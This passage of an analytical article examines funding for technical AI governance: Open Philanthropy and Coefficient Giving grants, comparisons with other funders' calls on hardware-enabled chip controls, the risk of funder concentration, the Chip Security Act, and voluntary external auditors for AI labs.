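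By March 2025 the US and UK governments, OpenAI and Anthropic were using some of the funded benchmarks to help measure whether AI could assist with cyberattacks or the creation of pandemics. Berger doesn't name the benchmarks, and he is describing his own organisation's grants. Even so, their documented official use is wider than that of any project in the table, and the team that funded them was responsible for technical safety. Most of Open Philanthropy's support for model evaluations came from outside the governance RFP.

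Other evaluation grants were below the RFP's preferred range. Open Philanthropy's list includes $37,000 for SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, to improve its AI benchmarks, and $70,000 for Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, to improve a test of advanced mathematics. The team that trains people to work on catastrophic risks also supported two fellowship programmes run by ERA and a conference on technical AI governance, according to Longterm Wiki's *ERA*.

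### Coefficient Giving's spending since the RFP opened

All these sums are small compared with what the funder now spends on AI. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone, slightly more than in all of 2025, and in September it expected to commit more than $1 billion over the year.

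These totals don't show how much Coefficient Giving budgets for technical AI governance. It doesn't list governance among the areas the totals cover, and it doesn't say how it classifies projects that fall between teams, which include many evaluations. Dividing the Illinois grant by the annual total therefore wouldn't give the RFP's share. The figures do show that the funder's largest grants have grown. Its biggest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Most of its grants above $20 million for reducing global catastrophic risks date from 2026.

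Coefficient Giving's own staff initiate much of this funding. They encourage the grantees they rate most highly to propose larger budgets, and they can decide quickly when they are convinced. They approved an initial $10 million for Jacob Tsimerman's new institute only 12 days after the first conversation with him. The institute will encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety. Some applicants to the RFP could have waited longer than 12 days for a response to a form that takes an hour to complete.

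Epoch AI's latest grant is the most relevant to technical AI governance, because Epoch's data on AI trends can inform rules such as computing-power thresholds. Muehlhauser and a colleague, Catherine Brewer, recommended a renewal of $68 million over three years. Epoch received $4.1 million in general support in 2025, and the renewal is more than double the funder's total support for Epoch over the previous four years. Epoch plans to roughly triple its capacity, do more work on benchmarks and data, and start new programmes on the economics of AI. Not all of this work is technical governance, but the renewal averages almost $23 million a year, more than the full value of the OpenMined and Oxford grants combined.

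## How does this funding fit into the wider field?

Open Philanthropy gave five examples of technical AI governance. In 2024, Anka Reuel, Ben Bucknall and their co-authors surveyed the field much more fully. They define it as "technical analysis and tools for supporting the effective governance of AI" and sort its open problems into a grid.

### The RFP on the map

The columns of the grid are targets, the parts of AI that someone might want to govern. The rows are capacities, the things people need to be able to do to govern them. Assessment means measuring a target, access means letting outsiders use or inspect it, verification means checking claims about it, and security means protecting it from theft and tampering. Bucknall explains in *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance*, a talk on the paper, that two more capacities cut across all the targets. Operationalisation turns principles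 into usable procedures and standards, and ecosystem monitoring tracks how the whole field is changing.

Four of the RFP's examples fit into the grid as follows.

| | Data | Compute | Models | Deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assessment | | Compute governance | Model evaluations | |
| Access | | | Privacy-preserving transparency | |
| Verification | | Compute governance | Privacy-preserving transparency | |
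| Security | | Compute governance | Cybersecurity for model weights | |

The fifth example, safety and security standards for developers, belongs under operationalisation. Bucknall himself puts model evaluations under assessment of models. The other placements follow from the definitions, and a few are debatable. For instance, privacy-preserving transparency could also go in the data column, since ZkAudit can prove which data a company trained a model on.

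Even so, the RFP's examples leave half of the grid almost empty. None is mainly about data or what happens to a model after release. Reuel, Bucknall and their co-authors are interested in models that resist malicious modification, which would give governments another way to limit misuse once anyone can download the weights. The examples also omit access to computing power for researchers who can't afford it. The definition leaves out ecosystem monitoring too, although Open Philanthropy listed a database of AI incidents among the other projects it might fund.

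Projects in the empty cells were still eligible, because the five items were only examples. The requirement that every project bear on catastrophic risk probably excluded more work than the list did. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Technical AI Governance* has no such requirement. Its definition, which is identical to the one Reuel, Bucknall and their co-authors use, covers capturing AI's benefits as well as addressing its risks. The RFP ruled out a tool for detecting bias in hiring software, but such a tool would count as technical AI governance under this definition.

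The Oxford initiative also describes three uses for the field: finding where governance is needed, judging which actions would work, and supplying mechanisms to carry them out. Open Philanthropy's definition clearly includes the last two. It includes the first only if finding where governance is needed counts as answering "technical questions that can inform governance decisions". The difference is small in practice, though Open Philanthropy's definition puts more weight on vetting proposed actions, while the Oxford initiative's puts more on noticing problems early.

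### Funders with a narrower brief

Three other funders invited applications for technical work in the same period, and each asked for something much more specific.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEGs)* (2024) came first, followed by the AI Safety Fund's *RFP* in December 2024 and Longview Philanthropy's *Request for Proposals on Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms (HEMs)* in 2025.

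| Funder | Closing date | Total on offer | Size of a grant | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy | 25 January 2026 | Not stated | Usually $200,000 to $2 million a year at first | Six areas of AI governance |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 6 October 2024 | $1 million to $4 million | Not stated | One family of chip designs |
| AI Safety Fund | 31 January 2025 | Not stated | At most $500,000, for up to a year | Identity checks and evaluations for AI agents |
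| Longview Philanthropy | 6 June 2025 | $2 million to $10 million | Not stated for most projects | Hardware-enabled mechanisms |

The Survival and Flourishing Fund had the narrowest scope, funding work on flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (flexHEGs). A flexHEG is a secure processor that sits with an AI chip inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. It checks every instruction before it reaches the chip and blocks any that would break the current rules, such as a limit on the size of a training run. The parties to an agreement can change the rules together by sending a cryptographically signed update. If somebody tries to tamper with the enclosure, sensors with their own power supply disable the chip.

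The fund wanted prototypes within 12 months and offered to pay extra for speed. It would not consider proposals on anything else, though it welcomed projects that stress-tested the design or challenged the assumptions behind it. By default, grantees had to publish their designs so that rival governments could inspect them.

A year was ambitious, because although components of a flexHEG might be ready in that time, Longview Philanthropy later estimated that a dedicated organisation would need two to three years to produce working devices. Longview considered starting such an organisation with $2 million to $10 million, the same range as its whole budget for the round, so a single award could have used up most of the money.

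Longview's brief was broader, but it described some of the desired results in detail. For chip location, Longview asked for a working prototype with landmark servers, secure communication with leading NVIDIA chips, protection against faked delays and an accuracy of about 100 to 500 km. An engineer can test a device against these requirements. An accuracy of 500 km would distinguish a chip in Kuala Lumpur from one in southern China, but reliably showing that a chip in Hanoi is not across the Chinese border would require an accuracy better than about 100 km.

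Longview also prioritized a limiter on how fast data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. A large model's weights take up hundreds of gigabytes. If the limiter allowed one megabyte a second, a thief would need almost six days to copy 500 gigabytes, which would give the developer time to notice. Such a limit is easy to set in software, but Longview wanted one that would survive an attack by a foreign state or by an employee with privileged access.

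Longview also saw these devices as useful against an adversary who would cheat if nobody found out. Against that adversary, a device only has to make tampering risky or expensive, and inspections and cameras can help. Longview saw no need for special hardware to check on ordinary companies, which mostly aren't looking for ways to break the rules. A hostile state that doesn't mind getting caught can probably defeat any device in its possession.

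Longview's specification would have suited engineers who wanted to build a verification device for data centres. Open Philanthropy required applicants to bring a plan and explain how it would make a catastrophe less likely. Longview had already written most of that explanation, and it didn't expect a finished plan with the first form. It offered to develop one with strong candidates or find them collaborators, and it accepted companies on the same terms as universities. For hardware work, this seems a better way to attract people who know how to build secure chips but have never thought about AI treaties. Open Philanthropy's open-ended invitation had brought in few promising proposals on verification by December 2025.

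A funder that writes a detailed specification may specify the wrong thing, or something that others are about to build. NVIDIA demonstrated its own location software within months of Longview's deadline. An independent prototype would still be useful, because a regulator shouldn't have to rely on the seller's servers, but it would no longer be needed to show that the method can work. An open invitation leaves room for ideas the funder hasn't had, so it was the better choice for the many parts of technical AI governance where nobody yet knows what to build.

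The AI Safety Fund, which leading AI companies helped to set up, covered topics missing from Open Philanthropy's examples. It sought proposals for cryptographic identities for AI agents, because an agent that makes purchases or changes files for someone may need to prove which agent it is and who is responsible for it. It also sought methods for detecting tampering, tests of unexpected behaviour, and watermarks and other ways to mark AI-generated media. Most of this work concerns deployment. The fund promised that criticism of its own funders would not disqualify a proposal, which matters because researchers may be testing those companies' products.

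None of the three made training data its main subject, so that column of the grid had no dedicated round among these funders.

### How much one funder matters

A donor who provides most of a field's money can influence researchers without pressuring them. Researchers have a reason to choose questions that interest the donor, and they may keep quiet about work they think the donor has got wrong.

Open Philanthropy was large enough for this to be a concern. It estimated in the RFP that all philanthropy motivated by catastrophic risk from AI was probably below $200 million a year. The other donors it advised would probably give over $50 million in total in 2024. That left less than $150 million for Open Philanthropy and everyone else, so Open Philanthropy's share was at most about three-quarters. The $200 million estimate may have been slightly low, since Open Philanthropy went on to commit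 $168 million to technical safety, security and fieldbuilding that year.

Coefficient Giving is expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026, over five times the 2024 estimate for all donors combined. Its share could have fallen below half only if other donors are now also giving more than $1 billion a year.

In the RFP, Open Philanthropy encouraged other philanthropists to enter the field and was especially keen to hear from anyone looking to give $500,000 a year or more. Its stated reason was a shortage of money. More donors would ease that shortage and would also dilute Open Philanthropy's influence, though it did not give that as a reason.

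Open Philanthropy's stated openness to applicants who disagreed with its staff is encouraging but hard to check. A list of grants to such applicants would be stronger evidence. The funder's interest in research that finds a policy proposal unworkable is a better sign, because a funded researcher could conclude that chip tracking is a bad idea.

More donors would not necessarily bring more variety. Open Philanthropy's list of alternative funders for small projects included Longview and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which both worry about catastrophic risks from AI and both considered flexHEGs worth funding. However, the donors whom Open Philanthropy advised turned down most of its recommendations. Each typically had other advisers and was interested in only some kinds of project.

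Philanthropy provides only part of the field's funding. Google, Microsoft and Meta gave OpenMined early funding, and NVIDIA developed its location software as a commercial product. Large hardware programmes may eventually depend on government funding. Longview Philanthropy, for example, invited proposals to plan a larger effort on tamper resistance, of the kind that the US defence research agency DARPA might run. A dominant donor has the most influence over work that has no customer yet, such as verifying compliance with a treaty that no country has signed.

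The concern seems justified, and closing the RFP strengthened it somewhat. An open call lets strangers propose questions that the funder hasn't considered. Leaving the choice of new organisations to Coefficient Giving's staff may well produce better ones, but it gives a small team more control over the agenda.

### Chip tracking in Congress

American lawmakers are close to creating large new demand for one of these tools. The Chip Security Act would require the Commerce Department to make companies track the location of their exported AI chips or keep checking the stock. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it and two other export-control bills to the annual defence bill. His was the last approval needed to attach them, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). The act is not yet law, but Congress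 has passed a defence bill every year for more than half a century.

The smuggling it targets is no longer in serious dispute. At a Senate hearing the same day, NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said he believed computers containing the company's chips were being smuggled into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang maintained that NVIDIA had complied with the export controls.

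However, the act may not lead to much use of the timing method. According to Newsroom America, the draft allows three approaches: facility inspections, company statements, and signals that reveal a chip's location. Verification is supposed to replace companies' statements about their own chips. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) examined the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 and found that a single mechanism, chosen by the Commerce Department, would satisfy it. Rehman, who has no legal training, also objects that the text calls for "periodic" inspections. If owners know when inspectors are coming, they can move chips back beforehand.

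That version gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date the act becomes law. If the final text keeps this wording, officials can more easily justify requiring a location check that has already worked in many data centres than one that exists only in a report. A check that runs at unpredictable times would also solve much of Rehman's problem with inspections.

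The RFP's grants should not get credit for the bill. Lawmakers introduced it in May 2025, a month after the general support grant to IAPS, and neither of the two grants that can be traced to the RFP was for locating chips. Researchers and lawmakers were in contact. Foster gave a keynote at a Washington conference that the research nonprofit FAR.AI organised with RAND and two other think tanks, and the proposals discussed there included legislation on chip location, according to *FAR.AI Launches Inaugural Technical Innovations for AI Policy Conference* (2025). The conference opened on 31 May, after the bill was introduced, so it can't have prompted the bill.

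### Auditors by the end of the year

Demand for tools that help outsiders examine AI models is growing too. SpaceX, Google, Meta, NVIDIA, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026 to monitor model safety, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post. By the same date, they will announce how they plan to introduce controls that keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027.

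Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the commitments are voluntary and that no date is set for the auditors to finish their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract. It would also choose and pay its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid an unwelcome finding.

Secure enclaves and zero-knowledge proofs would help with only part of this work. An auditor under a confidentiality agreement can examine a model on the company's own machines, and checking internal controls means reading logs and questioning staff. Enclaves would help more when the auditor wants to keep its test questions secret or the company won't give an outsider direct access to its weights. Two of the six companies have some experience of this. Anthropic took part in OpenMined's 2024 trial, and Google's AI laboratory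 supplied the model for the later tests with real secrets.

Zero-knowledge proofs would be most useful to people who don't trust the auditor either, but the proofs are still too slow for models as large as the ones these six companies sell.
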